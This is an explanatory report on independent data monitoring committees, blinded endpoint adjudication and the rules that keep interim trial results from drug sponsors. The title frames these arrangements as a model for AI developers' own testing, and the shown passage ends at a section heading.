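# Independent data monitoring committees and blinded endpoint adjudication in sponsor-run clinical trials, and their use as a model for AI developers' own testing

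## What the two kinds of committee do and where they came from

A company that develops a drug usually also pays for, designs and runs the trials that regulators use to decide whether to approve it. Two kinds of committee make some of the judgments during a trial in place of the company. A data monitoring committee (DMC), also called a data and safety monitoring board, is a group of outside experts who compare the treatment groups' results as they come in and recommend that the trial continue, change or stop. An adjudication committee is a group of specialists who read the medical records behind each reported heart attack, stroke or tumour progression and decide whether it counts as one, without knowing which treatment the patient received. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have the same conflict of interest as drug companies because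 they test their own products and have a stake in the results.

### A trial in outline

A hypothetical company is testing a new pill meant to prevent heart attacks and strokes. As the trial's sponsor, it starts the trial and takes responsibility for it. It recruits 10,000 people with heart disease, and a computer randomly assigns each of them to the pill or to a placebo, an identical-looking tablet with no active ingredient. This randomisation makes the two groups of 5,000 alike on average in age, smoking and everything else, including things nobody measured, so a later difference between them comes either from the pill or from luck. The trial is also blinded, which means that neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking what. In an open-label trial they do know, which is hard to avoid when, for example, one group has surgery and the other takes tablets.

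The endpoint is the outcome that the trial counts, here a first heart attack or stroke within three years. Suppose 460 people in the pill group have one, against 500 in the placebo group. Researchers usually report such a result as a hazard ratio, which is the pill group's hazard divided by the placebo group's. The hazard is the rate at which people who have not yet had the event go on to have it. When events are fairly uncommon and follow-up is equally long in both groups, the hazard ratio is close to the ratio of the counts, here 460/500, or 0.92. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so 0.92 suggests that the pill cuts the rate by about 8%.

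If the company ran the same trial again, luck alone would change those counts, and a confidence interval shows how much this could affect the hazard ratio. With *a* and *b* events in the two groups, the limits of a rough 95% interval are the hazard ratio divided by and multiplied by exp(1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*)). Here that gives 0.81 to 1.04. Over many repetitions of the trial, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true ratio. This one includes 1, so no one can conclude from the trial whether the pill works.

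### Two openings for the sponsor's interest

Suppose the company could see the results halfway through the trial. The pill group has had 130 heart attacks and 85 strokes, and the placebo group has had 175 heart attacks and 70 strokes. The pill seems to prevent heart attacks and may be causing strokes. If the company could still amend the protocol (the trial's written plan), it could drop strokes from the endpoint, which would improve the interim ratio from 0.88 to 0.74. It could offer a respectable scientific reason for the change and might sincerely believe it. It could also improve the ratio more subtly, for example by admitting fewer of the patients who seem to do badly on the pill.

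The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs may be sold in the United States, argued in its March 2006 guidance, *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees*, that organisers who have seen interim comparisons cannot keep that knowledge out of their decisions about changing the trial, and that any changes they then make damage the credibility of the result. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols by Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues (2025), cites a review of company-initiated randomised trials that received ethics approval in Denmark in 1994–95. In a third of the protocols, the sponsor had access to the accumulating data. Some sponsors still have such access. The guide reprints a sample passage from a trial of a spatial repellent against malaria in Kenya, in which the interim results go to the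 monitoring board, the funder, the sponsor and the consumer-products company SC Johnson, and the sponsor rather than the board decides whether to stop on grounds of efficacy. Hróbjartsson and colleagues chose their samples for clear reporting, so including this one does not imply that they endorse the trial's design.

Someone still has to see the comparative data (results split by treatment group) during the trial, because if the pill were doubling the rate of strokes, waiting three years to find out would be indefensible. The DMC's members see these data and the sponsor does not. This arrangement also benefits the sponsor. Suppose that halfway through, a rival's trial shows that a similar drug prevents a third kind of event, and the sponsor wants to add that event to its own endpoint. If it has seen no comparative data, it can make the change without anyone suspecting that it picked the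 endpoint to suit the results.

The count of events can also be biased. Medical records are often ambiguous, so someone has to decide whether chest pain with a slightly raised blood marker for heart damage was a heart attack, or whether an hour of slurred speech followed by a clear scan was a stroke. In the finished trial described earlier, the pill group had 460 events and the placebo group had 500. If company doctors who knew the treatments struck out 25 doubtful events in the pill group and none in the placebo group, the ratio would become 0.87, with an interval from 0.77 to 0.99. Because that interval excludes 1, those 25 decisions would turn an inconclusive trial into a successful one.

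Equally strict reviewers who did not know the treatments would strike out events in both groups at about the same rate, say 25 in one and 27 in the other, and the ratio would stay at 0.92. They can misjudge many patients without favouring either group. Adjudication committees work on this principle. The FDA considered them most valuable where the endpoint is subjective or complicated to define, and where the treatment is not blinded. Adjudicators can remain blind even in an open-label trial because they work from records and never meet the patients.

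### Why the committees stay apart, and who else is watching

*Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft revision of the FDA's guidance, advises against having one panel both monitor the data and adjudicate endpoints, because DMC members see unblinded data. A member who has just learned that strokes are running higher in one group, and who can tell which group a patient belongs to, will find it hard to judge that patient's borderline scan impartially. The FDA treats results as unblinded even when the groups are labelled only A and B, because the pattern of results can itself reveal information.

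The DMC still depends on the adjudication committee, though not vice versa. The tables the DMC reads include adjudicated events, so when adjudication is slow, the DMC has to work from the hospitals' unconfirmed reports.

Several other bodies also oversee a trial, and their work is easy to confuse with a DMC's. The most useful distinction is whether a body sees outcomes by treatment group. The table follows the division of labour in the FDA's draft.

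| Body | Task | Sees outcomes by treatment group? |
|---|---|---|
| DMC | Weighs benefit against harm in the whole trial and recommends continuing, changing or stopping it | Yes, both safety and efficacy |
| Adjudication committee | Decides whether each reported event meets the endpoint's definition | No |
| Institutional review board (IRB), or ethics board | Judges before and during the trial whether the risks to participants are acceptable | Generally no |
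| Steering committee | Follows recruitment, drop-outs and overall event rates, and proposes changes to the protocol | No |
| Site monitors | Check patients' records and the hospitals' compliance with the protocol | No |
| Safety reviewers, often the sponsor's own team | Decide which adverse events to recommend reporting to the regulator | Sometimes, for the events in question, but never efficacy |

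An IRB has too little information to act as the guardian of patients in a running trial. A trial may have many IRBs, each responsible for the patients at its own site, and they usually learn what a DMC has recommended only through the investigators or the sponsor. The steering committee knows the trial in detail and usually includes representatives of the sponsor, so the FDA wants it to remain blind to the outcomes in each group.

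The sponsor's safety team does the work closest to the DMC's. By reading reports one at a time, it can catch harms so rare in ordinary life that a single case raises the alarm, such as agranulocytosis (a sudden collapse in white blood cells) or Stevens-Johnson syndrome (a blistering skin reaction). But a heart attack in a 70-year-old with heart disease would be unremarkable in either group of the invented trial, and only a comparison of rates can show whether the pill is causing more heart attacks. The FDA therefore wants a DMC or another independent group to make such comparisons.

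Safety reviewers and a DMC also use the same data to answer different questions. Reviewers decide whether to report a suspected harm to the regulator, and the FDA wants them to do so without seeing whether the drug works. A DMC has to weigh the harm against the drug's benefit. If a drug causes some bleeding but prevents many deaths, its trial may be worth continuing. A DMC may therefore need stronger evidence of harm to recommend stopping or substantially changing a trial than reviewers need to file a report.

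### From the Greenberg Report to the present rules

DMCs began in publicly funded research. Some trials had them by the early 1960s, chiefly large ones under the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Veterans Affairs that tested whether a treatment prolonged life or prevented events such as heart attacks. In 1967 an outside advisory group proposed a formal monitoring committee in its recommendations to NIH's National Heart Institute, which became known as the Greenberg Report. According to the FDA, the group reasoned that somebody had to watch the accumulating data to keep participants safe, and that people closely involved in designing and running a trial might not be fully objective about signs of trouble, so it recommended bringing in outside experts.

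The Greenberg Report dealt with the government's own trials, so its argument rests on scientists' attachment to their studies, which can exist without a financial stake. Commercial sponsors began using DMCs later, mostly from the 1990s. The FDA gives several reasons for the shift. More company trials were counting deaths and major illness, and companies were running trials jointly with government agencies that often required a DMC. Scientists had become more aware of how a trial can mislead, especially if it stops early because the drug looks good. IRBs worried about who was watching over patients in trials spread across many hospitals. Statisticians were also developing better methods for interim analysis, which examines a trial's data before the trial is complete, and sponsors needed someone to do these analyses.

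The FDA issued a first draft of its guidance in November 2001 and the final text in March 2006. It issued a draft revision in February 2024 in response to changes since then. DMCs had spread to trials of modest size and to fields such as rare diseases, some now oversaw a company's whole programme of trials on a drug, and their charters (the documents that fix a committee's membership, tasks and rules) had grown longer. In July 2026 the FDA's page for the revision listed it as neither final nor in effect, and the FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, a list with entries from January to 20 October 2026, contains no final version. The 2006 text therefore remains current.

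Neither text is legally binding. US rules require a sponsor to set up a DMC only for emergency research without the participants' consent, such as a trial that enrols people who arrive at hospital unconscious. For all other trials, the FDA can only recommend one. Its 2024 draft "strongly" recommends a DMC where participants risk death or serious illness, while the 2006 text advises against one for most clinical studies because it adds cost and complexity. A short trial of a remedy for a minor symptom may end before a committee could usefully meet. If a short trial carries serious risks, the FDA suggests building in pauses so that a DMC can review the data from one batch of patients before the next batch enrols.

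Funders can demand more than the regulator does. NIH has had its own monitoring policy for clinical trials since 1998 and began replacing it in 2026. In *NIH Releases Draft Resources and Launches Policy Engagement Efforts to Support Clinical Research*, Jorgenson (2026) invited comments before NIH released a draft on 2 November. CITI Program, which provides research-ethics training, reports in its notice *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy* that the draft would extend the monitoring requirements from clinical trials to all clinical research that NIH supports, with closer oversight for riskier studies. Comments are due by 6 January 2027.

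The international standard is also permissive. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common technical rules. Under ICH's *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2026), a sponsor "may consider" establishing an independent DMC and "may also" establish an adjudication committee where appropriate. Adjudicators should typically be blind to treatment, whether or not the trial is blinded. Both committees should have relevant expertise, written procedures and a record of their decisions. Their members' conflicts of interest should be "managed", which does not require members to be free of conflicts. The ICH glossary has an entry for the independent DMC but does not define independence. The FDA published an earlier version for American use as *E6(R3) Good Clinical Practice* (2025), again as nonbinding guidance.

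Because so much is left to the sponsor, it matters how many trials have a DMC, but the figures are old and patchy. Hróbjartsson and colleagues report a DMC in 29% of trial protocols approved in Switzerland, Germany and Canada between 2000 and 2003, and in about 40% of trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov between 2007 and 2010. The two samples differ too much to establish a rise. The low shares are not in themselves a sign of neglect, since many trials are short or carry little risk. It would be more useful to know how many large, dangerous trials lack a DMC, but these totals don't show that. A later figure of 58%, for protocols from 2016, is the share that stated whether or not there would be a DMC, so it is not evidence of continued growth.

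## Who sits on a data monitoring committee and who chooses them

A sponsor that sets up a DMC usually chooses its members too. According to the FDA's 2024 draft guidance, the sponsor, the steering committee or both generally appoint them. The steering committee usually includes people from the sponsor, so the sponsor usually has a say even when the committee makes the appointments. The FDA still wants the DMC to be independent of the sponsor, and conflict-of-interest rules, contracts and charters are attempts to protect that independence when the sponsor has helped choose the members.

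### The members and the chair

DMCs commonly have three to eight members, according to *Issues in data monitoring and interim analysis of trials* (Grant, Altman and colleagues, 2005), the full report of the British DAMOCLES study of DMCs. The study also reviewed research on how small groups make decisions. This research suggested that one person can dominate a group of three or four and some opinions may be missing, while in a group of twelve or more, members may be reluctant to speak and the group may drift towards riskier decisions.

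In the invented heart-pill trial, the company might appoint two cardiologists, a neurologist who treats strokes and a biostatistician. The FDA recommends clinicians from the relevant specialties and a biostatistician who knows the methods for analysing a trial's data more than once. This biostatistician votes, unlike the independent statistician, who prepares the committee's reports and is not a member. DAMOCLES gives a reason to appoint more than one clinician. It studied four committees that had faced difficult decisions, and one of them showed how relying heavily on a single clinician can distort the outcome.

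The FDA suggests considering an ethicist for the committee when a trial carries unusually high risks or has broad implications for public health. *Ethical preparedness of data monitoring committees (DMCs) to oversee international clinical trials* reports interviews with 22 DMC members in Africa, the Americas, South Asia and the UK, who disagreed about whether ethicists were helpful. Of the 13 charters examined in *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials* (Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), 11 described the expertise that members needed. All 11 required clinicians and biostatisticians, but only one required expertise in ethics.

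The chair is the most important member. In *Recommendations for data monitoring committees from the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative* (2017), Calis, Archdeacon and colleagues present the conclusions of CTTI, a public-private partnership that works to improve clinical trials. They consider earlier service on a DMC essential for a chair and warn against choosing someone merely for being eminent. The chair has to draw out the other members, bring them to a consensus without forcing one, and keep the sponsor from interfering. DAMOCLES came to a similar view and added that a good chair withholds any opinion until the others have discussed the matter fully.

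### Screening for conflicts of interest

The FDA considers committee members independent only if they have no role in designing or running the trial, or in deciding what counts as an endpoint, outside their committee work. Apart from their pay for serving, they should have no significant financial or other important connection with the sponsor or the trial's organisers, nor any relationship that could even appear to affect their objectivity. The FDA also bars continuing financial relationships with the sponsor's direct competitors, who might profit if the trial failed.

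Conflicts can also be intellectual. A cardiologist who has argued for years that drugs of this type are useless may read an ambiguous interim result as confirmation, even with no financial stake in the trial. The FDA considers people known for strong views on the treatment usually unsuitable for the committee. It leaves sponsors to vet candidates for both financial and intellectual conflicts.

Words such as "significant" leave borderline cases unsettled. Susan Ellenberg of the University of Pennsylvania lists some in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* (Ellenberg, 2012): people who own any stock in the sponsor, investigators in another of its trials, and doctors who give paid talks for it. Sponsors often exclude such people, she writes, but not always. Calis and colleagues would treat past service on a DMC for the same sponsor but a different treatment as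 a minor conflict that disclosure can handle. They also want members to declare new conflicts at every meeting, since a member can acquire one during a trial that lasts for years.

The FDA acknowledges that a narrow and rigid definition of independence could exclude the most knowledgeable researchers from a DMC, because they have probably dealt with the companies and scientists in their field. AstraZeneca, Eli Lilly, GlaxoSmithKline and Novo Nordisk had this problem when they set up a shared DMC to oversee a long-running study of whether a class of diabetes drugs causes medullary thyroid cancer, a very rare disease. Major-Pedersen, McCullen and colleagues (2020) explain in *A joint industry-sponsored data monitoring committee model* that candidates independent of all four companies were hard to find because each company had long worked with many of the leading specialists. The study looks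 back at existing patient records and is not a randomised trial, but any field with few specialists and several rival companies will have the same problem.

The FDA's approach is to keep the membership independent and let better-informed people talk to the committee under restrictions. The charter can limit which data a sponsor's representative or an investigator may see, which parts of a meeting they may attend, and what they may discuss. This works well for facts about the trial, such as why one hospital is losing patients, but less well for knowledge of the disease and the drug. Members need that knowledge most when they review the comparative data alone and can't ask anyone else.

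Candidates also screen themselves. QMUL's *DAMOCLES Charter DMC* (2022), a charter template from Queen Mary University of London, describes the ideal member as independent and constructively critical, "but also supportive of aims and methods of the trial". Anyone with major reservations may decline to join. This is sensible up to a point, because someone who thinks a trial should never have started is badly placed to judge whether it should continue. But it also means the committee starts without anyone who seriously doubts the trial's design.

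### Contracts, pay and lawsuits

Members of a company trial's DMC sign a contract, usually with the company. Many companies use the same contract they give product-development consultants, according to *Data monitoring committees* (Fleming, DeMets and colleagues, 2017), a position paper from an expert meeting in June 2015. These contracts contain many provisions on matters such as intellectual property, which are important when a company is buying ideas. But a DMC member's job is to protect patients and the integrity of the trial, which may require giving the company very unwelcome advice. Fleming and colleagues therefore favour a separate "independent scientist" agreement, which some companies already use. Their group included employees of Merck and AstraZeneca, so the criticism comes partly from within the industry.

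The FDA accepts that members receive compensation and sets no limit on it. Grant and colleagues' review suggested a stricter policy, under which the sponsor would cover members' costs and any other reward would be too small to affect their decisions.

Members can also be sued, for example by a patient injured in the trial who argues that the committee should have stopped it sooner, or by an investor who argues that the committee should not have stopped it. Few DMCs have ended up in court, but Fleming and colleagues had heard of several members who had been sued or deposed over the previous decade. Ellenberg could cite no cases because the ones her colleagues had worked on all ended in confidential settlements, so outsiders cannot tell how large the risk is.

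The usual protection is indemnity, a promise by the sponsor to cover a member's legal costs and damages. Fleming and colleagues found three terms in company contracts that they considered unacceptable:

- The member has to indemnify the sponsor.
- The sponsor pays only if the member uses the sponsor's lawyers.
- The sponsor need not pay if the member was negligent, but the contract does not explain how anyone would decide this.

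The sponsor's lawyers owe their first duty to the sponsor. If a committee member's best defence is that the committee warned the company and the company ignored it, those lawyers will be reluctant to argue it.

Some participants in the 2015 meeting feared that full protection from liability would make committees reckless. Others pointed out that car insurance covers negligent drivers without causing an unacceptable amount of bad driving. Most participants thought that members worried about personal ruin would make worse decisions, and the paper takes the same view. It proposes that sponsors indemnify members unless a court finds gross negligence, wilful misconduct or fraud, and that members choose their own lawyers. Many of its authors sit on DMCs and would benefit from these terms.

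Ellenberg would prefer members to buy their own insurance and add the premium to their fee, but she concedes that insurers know too little about the risk to price it. US federal law forbids agencies to indemnify people who are not government employees, so several NIH institutes arrange cover for their trials' committee members through contractors. Only one of the 13 charters that Eckstein and colleagues examined, from a publicly funded British trial, mentioned indemnity for members. Members of the other 12 committees may still have been indemnified through their contracts.

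### The charter

The FDA recommends that every DMC have a charter, which should state the questions the committee will address and the recommendations it can make. All members should agree to the charter before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient enrols, so that nobody can fit the rules to the results. For the same reason, the charter should bar the committee from redesigning the trial once it has seen unblinded data.

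According to the FDA, the charter of a data monitoring committee (DMC) should at minimum explain how the sponsor chose the members, who votes, and how the sponsor checks for conflicts of interest, including service on the DMCs of related or competing products. It should also state how often the committee meets, who may attend each part of a meeting, how many members make a quorum, and who keeps the minutes. It should give the schedule of planned analyses and the arrangements for keeping interim results confidential.

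The charter's provisions on membership should include procedures for removing members or disbanding the committee, and for telling the FDA the reasons. A sponsor that appoints a committee may also be able to disband it, and having to explain why to the FDA discourages that.

Either the sponsor or the committee may write the first draft of the charter. Fleming and colleagues want the committee to share the lead, because they think charters have become long, legalistic and in some cases restrictive. Some charters limit the number of meetings or prescribe the format of the reports. Others limit the committee's review to safety. In the heart pill trial, a limit on meetings could stop the members from meeting again when strokes suddenly rise, and a safety-only rule could stop them from weighing those strokes against the heart attacks the pill seems to prevent. Fleming and colleagues also dislike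 rigid voting rules and prefer members to talk until they agree. They would like a charter to state principles and leave the committee to apply them.

Detailed procedures, fixed in advance, make it easier to show afterwards that nobody changed course because of what they had seen, but they help little if they leave out the hard cases. Only two of the 13 charters that Eckstein and colleagues collected covered a disagreement between the committee and the sponsor or trial leadership, and both came from publicly funded trials. Four gave no information on how the committee should reach its decisions, and only five expressly provided for members to review the charter before joining or at their first meeting. The sample is small and limited to charters the researchers could get, and three of the five commercial ones became available through lawsuits, so they may not be typical.

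### What the sponsor's choice can do

Even if every member of a DMC passes the FDA's test, the sponsor has still chosen them from a larger group of people who would also have passed. It can pick experts it expects to be patient with an ambiguous safety signal, without any improper arrangement and without the experts knowing why it picked them. Members who want to serve again also have a reason to avoid a reputation for being difficult.

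Sponsors often appoint the same people repeatedly, because experienced members are scarce and a chair needs previous experience. Calis and colleagues think demand already exceeds the supply of qualified people, and the Society for Clinical Trials has called for training to close the gap. One of Fleming's co-authors disclosed serving on the monitoring boards of at least eleven drug companies. This is not evidence of bias, and someone with eleven clients depends less on each of them than someone with a single client does. Sponsors also have a reason not to appoint obvious friends, because doing so would make a favourable result less credible.

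A well-known dispute over a member's financial ties concerns rofecoxib (Vioxx), a painkiller that Merck withdrew from the market because of its effects on the heart and blood vessels. Ellenberg writes that people who later examined its trials closely discovered that the DMC chair in one important trial had "nontrivial financial relationships" with the manufacturer. She does not name the trial, but the description fits VIGOR, which compared rofecoxib with naproxen, an older painkiller.

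The chair's financial ties are documented, but their effect on his judgment is an inference. According to Ellenberg, the discovery of the ties strengthened many people's belief, "fairly or unfairly", that he might have looked at the safety data less rigorously than he would have without them, perhaps without realising it. To support that belief, a critic would need to know what the committee saw at each meeting and argue that members without such ties would have recommended something different. Even complete minutes might not settle the matter, because careful people can disagree about how to respond to an early excess of heart problems. Ellenberg herself thinks nobody can ever prove or disprove this kind of influence. If she is right, the only useful time to deal with a chair's financial ties is before the trial begins.

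Public sponsors can also pressure their committees. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of NIH, ran the monitoring for the Women's Health Initiative, a group of large, publicly funded trials that included tests of hormone therapy. According to Ellenberg, who draws on an account by Janet Wittes and others, the institute's staff took a full part in the committee's sessions, refused to let it discuss its recommendations without them, and at times pressed it on what to recommend. Many outside experts depend on NIH for research grants, so they may hesitate to insist on advice that its staff dislike. The institute later changed its policy to allow sessions without its staff.

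### What members report

It is unclear how common such pressure is. *Data monitoring in randomized controlled trials* (Clemens, Elbourne and colleagues, 2005) describes three surveys from DAMOCLES. The first sought information on 45 trials published in 2000 and received replies for 31, of which only four had a DMC. The second covered 36 British trials under way in 2001–02, 20 of them with a DMC. For the third, researchers questioned 25 organisations about their policies. All 25 responded, and few had a formal policy. Practice varied widely. But the first two surveys covered only 24 trials with a DMC, too few to estimate how often members have ties to sponsors, and they predate the FDA's final guidance of 2006.

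Of the 143 respondents to CTTI's later survey, 76 were DMC members and most of the others organised committees for sponsors. CTTI also held focus groups with 43 people, by Calis and colleagues' count. The members reported that they could work independently and that sponsors almost always accepted their recommendations. They had learned the work by doing it. Of the 72 who answered the question about training, six had received any formal training and 68 knew of no training programme. The interviews with 22 members in several countries gave similar results, with one member reporting training specific to DMCs. Many interviewees also felt that committees recruited members in a somewhat exclusive way.

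Fleming and colleagues recommend courses and apprenticeships, with each apprentice serving alongside an experienced member. This seems reasonable, although Grant and colleagues found no evidence for judging any training method. Apprenticeships would also widen the pool of possible members, which might do more for independence than the training itself.

The members' confidence in their own independence is weaker evidence. People seldom notice when a relationship has biased their judgment, and a survey of committee members is unlikely to include anyone sponsors considered too awkward to invite. The high rate at which sponsors accept recommendations is also easy to misread, because the most common recommendation, according to the FDA, is to continue the trial as designed, which a sponsor has no reason to reject. A better test would compare how committees with and without ties to the sponsor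 respond to similar data, but none of these studies attempted this.

### Taking the choice away from the sponsor

Some critics want an independent public body to appoint the members. Ellenberg thinks this may go too far, because she cannot picture one organisation assembling suitably expert committees for every trial the drug industry runs. In 2013 a government inspector reported that NIH was having trouble recruiting and training members for its own trials, which supports her view. Her objection is about capacity, so it would be weaker against a body that appointed committees only for a few large trials with many lives at stake. Such a body would also have to be separate from the agencies that fund trials, given what happened in the Women's Health Initiative.

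Ellenberg discusses in more detail two ways of vetting the sponsor's choices. In one, the FDA would examine the proposed members as it does candidates for its own advisory committees, and would reject anyone with an apparent conflict of interest. She expects this to be the more straightforward option but to require substantially more staff and money. Under the FDA's 2024 draft guidance, the agency may ask to see the charter in advance, including the sponsor's reasons for choosing the members, but the draft contains no procedure for rejecting a member.

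Alternatively, an ethics board could vet the members. Ellenberg considers it unrealistic to expect the many local boards in a large trial to study the members' finances. A central board responsible for all the sites could do so and could have the power to reject members, but in 2012 there was no consensus that trials should have central boards. The idea has since become more practical, and the FDA's draft includes instructions for studies in which a single board covers several institutions. The draft also recommends that boards ask about the scope and composition of the DMC when a trial is dangerous or involves vulnerable people, but asking would not give them the power to reject members. Under either form of vetting, the sponsor would still decide which acceptable candidates to put forward.

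A cheaper approach is to put someone between the sponsor and the members. Fleming and colleagues suggest that the academics on a steering committee could recruit members and that the trial's data centre could pay them. The sponsor would still provide the money but would have less direct contact with members. The four companies in the thyroid cancer study did something similar by sending fees and messages through a contract research organisation, a firm that runs studies for drug companies. Major-Pedersen and colleagues thought that the companies could also have left the search for candidates to that firm or to a professional body such as the American Thyroid Association. Neither would have been fully independent of the companies, since they were paying the firm, and members of the association had taken part in the companies' meetings.

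## How interim results reach the committee and are kept from the sponsor

A DMC can judge only the data it receives, and most of those data pass through the sponsor first. In a blinded trial, the sponsor usually has everything it would need to see how its drug is doing except the list of which patient received which treatment.

### From the hospital to the committee

When a patient in the heart pill trial has a heart attack, hospital staff record it on a case report form, the trial's standard record for each patient. Site monitors, who usually work for the sponsor or a contract research organisation, check the form. The FDA wants these monitors to remain blind to which treatment each patient receives. The data then go into the trial database, and the adjudication committee gets the medical records for the event.

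The sponsor often runs the database. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 company-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet* in 2008 and 2009. In 52 of them, the sponsor or a contract research organisation entered the data with no academic author involved. In one, academic authors entered the data alone. The sponsor's staff can therefore often count events. Halfway through the heart pill trial, they would know that 460 of the 10,000 patients had had a heart attack or stroke, but not that 215 of those patients were taking the pill and 245 the placebo.

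The independent statistician holds the treatment codes, matches them to the data and compares the treatment groups. The FDA advises that this person be separate from both the sponsor and the DMC and stay out of any discussion about changing the trial's design. The statistician's report often has two parts. The open part covers matters such as recruitment, drop-outs and late paperwork, with all patients pooled. The sponsor receives it and passes on whatever the hospitals and ethics boards need to know. The sponsor does not receive the closed part, which contains the comparative data.

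Meetings are divided in the same way. Investigators, the sponsor's representatives and even FDA staff may attend the open session, where they can answer questions about the trial or tell the committee about another trial's results. They then leave, and under the FDA's draft only the DMC's members and the statistician who prepared the analysis attend the closed session. Afterwards the committee may meet the sponsor again to pass on its recommendation.

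If the committee wants no changes, its written message can be as short as "The DMC recommends that the trial continue as designed." A longer message could reveal interim results. If the committee also asked to see the stroke figures again in two months, for example, the sponsor could infer that strokes were probably more common in one group. The FDA recommends separate minutes for the two sessions, with the records kept by the committee or the statistician's group. After the trial, the agency may ask for copies of them and for the data behind each interim analysis.

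Interim results are harder to protect in open-label trials, because doctors can see how their own patients fare on each treatment. Under the FDA's rule for these trials, only the DMC and the independent statistician should normally see the totals across all the hospitals. But if the database records each patient's treatment, the sponsor's staff may be able to produce those totals in a few minutes, so the protection depends on their choosing not to.

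### Why the labels A and B hide so little

Labelling the groups only A and B would not keep a sponsor blind, as the FDA recognises. Side effects can reveal which group is taking the drug. *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (Nissen, Wolski and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of a weight-loss drug in which 14.2% of patients on the drug had gastrointestinal adverse effects, compared with 1.9% on placebo. Anyone who knew that the drug upsets the stomach could have identified the groups from these figures.

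Labelling the groups A and B can also fail to hide the results, even when nobody knows which group is which. If both groups have had almost the same number of heart attacks halfway through the trial, a sponsor that sees the counts learns that its pill is probably not preventing many.

### What people do with interim results

Knowing the interim results can change a trial even if everyone means well. Doctors who hear that the pill group is ahead may stop enrolling their sickest patients, because half of them would get the placebo. Patients may drop out to get the pill elsewhere if it is already on sale. A sponsor that sees the results can enrol more patients if the trial looks promising but likely to fall just short, or save money by stopping the trial if it looks hopeless. Extending only the trials that would fall just short makes it more likely that a positive result will arise by chance.

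The FDA accepts some changes to a trial's size. If fewer people than expected are having heart attacks in the two groups combined, a sponsor or steering committee that has seen no comparative data can enlarge the trial without harming it. If the change depends on how large the drug's effect appears to be, the sponsor should have set the rule for it in advance, and a separate committee should apply that rule.

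Ellenberg gives the example of a sponsor testing whether a drug improves heart failure. Midway through the trial, another trial reports that the same drug or a related one greatly improves survival but has little effect on heart failure. The sponsor now wants to change its primary endpoint, the outcome that determines whether the trial succeeds, to survival. This would be scientifically reasonable.

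Suppose the trial's own statistician has been preparing the interim reports, knows that survival looks very good in this trial too, and helps decide on the switch. The statistician could bias the decision without revealing any numbers. If survival had looked poor, a few doubts from the statistician might have been enough to stop the switch, and outsiders can never find out whether the statistician would have raised them.

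A simple case shows how large the bias could be. Suppose the drug has no effect on either outcome and chance affects the two independently. A sponsor that commits to one endpoint at the start has a 2.5% chance of a statistically significant result that wrongly favours the drug. If it instead looks at the results halfway through and keeps whichever endpoint is ahead, that chance rises to about 4.5%. This is the probability that (max(*X*, *Y*) + *Z*)/√2 exceeds the usual threshold of 1.96, where *X* and *Y* are the two interim results, *Z* is the result from the second half for the chosen endpoint, and all three are on a standard scale. Waiting until the end and then picking the better endpoint would give 4.9%, which is only slightly higher. Heart failure and death are related, so the increase would be smaller in practice.

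The DMC knows most about how the trial is going, but it should not redesign a trial whose interim results it has seen. The FDA therefore wants the sponsor or the steering committee to propose any change that responds to outside evidence.

### The dispute over the independent statistician

The trial's main statistician traditionally prepared the interim reports. According to Ellenberg, most company trials and some government ones have since moved to two statisticians, one to work with the trial team on design and management and the other to analyse the interim data for the DMC. The FDA recommended this model in its 2006 guidance.

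Critics of the model worry that the second statistician may know too little about the trial. If the committee asks why a group of patients has no recorded follow-up, or wants an unplanned analysis, someone who has worked on the trial from the beginning can probably answer better. This is a serious problem because the committee has nobody else to ask in the closed session. The FDA acknowledges the problem in its draft, where it says the statisticians reporting to the DMC should be very familiar with the trial and have ample opportunity to examine the data, but it still prefers them to come from outside.

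Ellenberg describes an alternative in which the trial's main statistician also serves as the DMC's analyst. If anyone considers a major change to the design, a different statistician who has not seen the interim data works on that change. This arrangement is cheaper and lets the committee keep the better-informed analyst, but it protects only decisions that people recognise as major changes. The main statistician also helps with smaller decisions, such as how to treat missing data, and would know which choice favoured the drug. The main statistician could also discourage a proposed change before it became formal enough to require a substitute.

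Using a separate, second statistician seems the better choice for a company's trial, provided that this person joins early enough to learn the trial properly. In 2012 Ellenberg thought opinion was moving towards this arrangement, but it does not settle who pays the statistician. Lundh and colleagues argue that contract research organisations are not independent when they analyse a sponsor's data, because the sponsor hires them and can take its business elsewhere. An independent statistician at such a firm is in a similar position, although the DMC's own biostatistician can question the analysis.

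### How often sponsors have had access

Lundh and colleagues found that the protocols of 38 of the 69 *Lancet* trials (55%) gave the sponsor access to accumulating data during the trial. In two more, the sponsor had access through a representative on the DMC. The researchers could check this because *The Lancet* has required authors to submit their protocols since 2002. Two researchers classified each trial independently, and the third settled disagreements.

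They also looked at what these 40 protocols said about the sponsor's power to stop the trial early:

- In 24, the sponsor could stop for a broad range of reasons or without any constraint.
- In five, it could stop, but the protocol gave no criteria.
- In 11, the protocol did not describe whether it could stop.

A company that can watch the results and stop the trial at will can end it while the results favour its drug by chance, or before a harm becomes clear. The count of 40 does not separate access to comparative data from access to pooled data, which any sponsor running its own database has. Some of these sponsors may therefore never have seen results by treatment group, though the two with a seat on the DMC presumably did.

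The sample is also old and comes only from *The Lancet*. The trials appeared in 2008 and 2009, so many of the protocols probably predate the FDA's final guidance of 2006. Lundh and colleagues suspected that sponsors had a larger role in trials published in other journals, because *The Lancet* had the protocols and the staff to check them.

Support for keeping sponsors blind to interim results is strong but not universal. *Sharing interim trial results by the Data Safety Monitoring Board* reviews earlier surveys, including one of DMC biostatisticians, principal investigators and community members of ethics boards. All 40 biostatisticians wanted interim results kept from the sponsor, as did 119 of 152 investigators and 34 of 54 community members. Official practice was looser. Of 17 funders, regulators and other research organisations that answered a question about access, seven reported that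 everyone except the participants could see interim data or results, and only three limited access to the DMC and the trial's statistician.

### Which figures a committee can share

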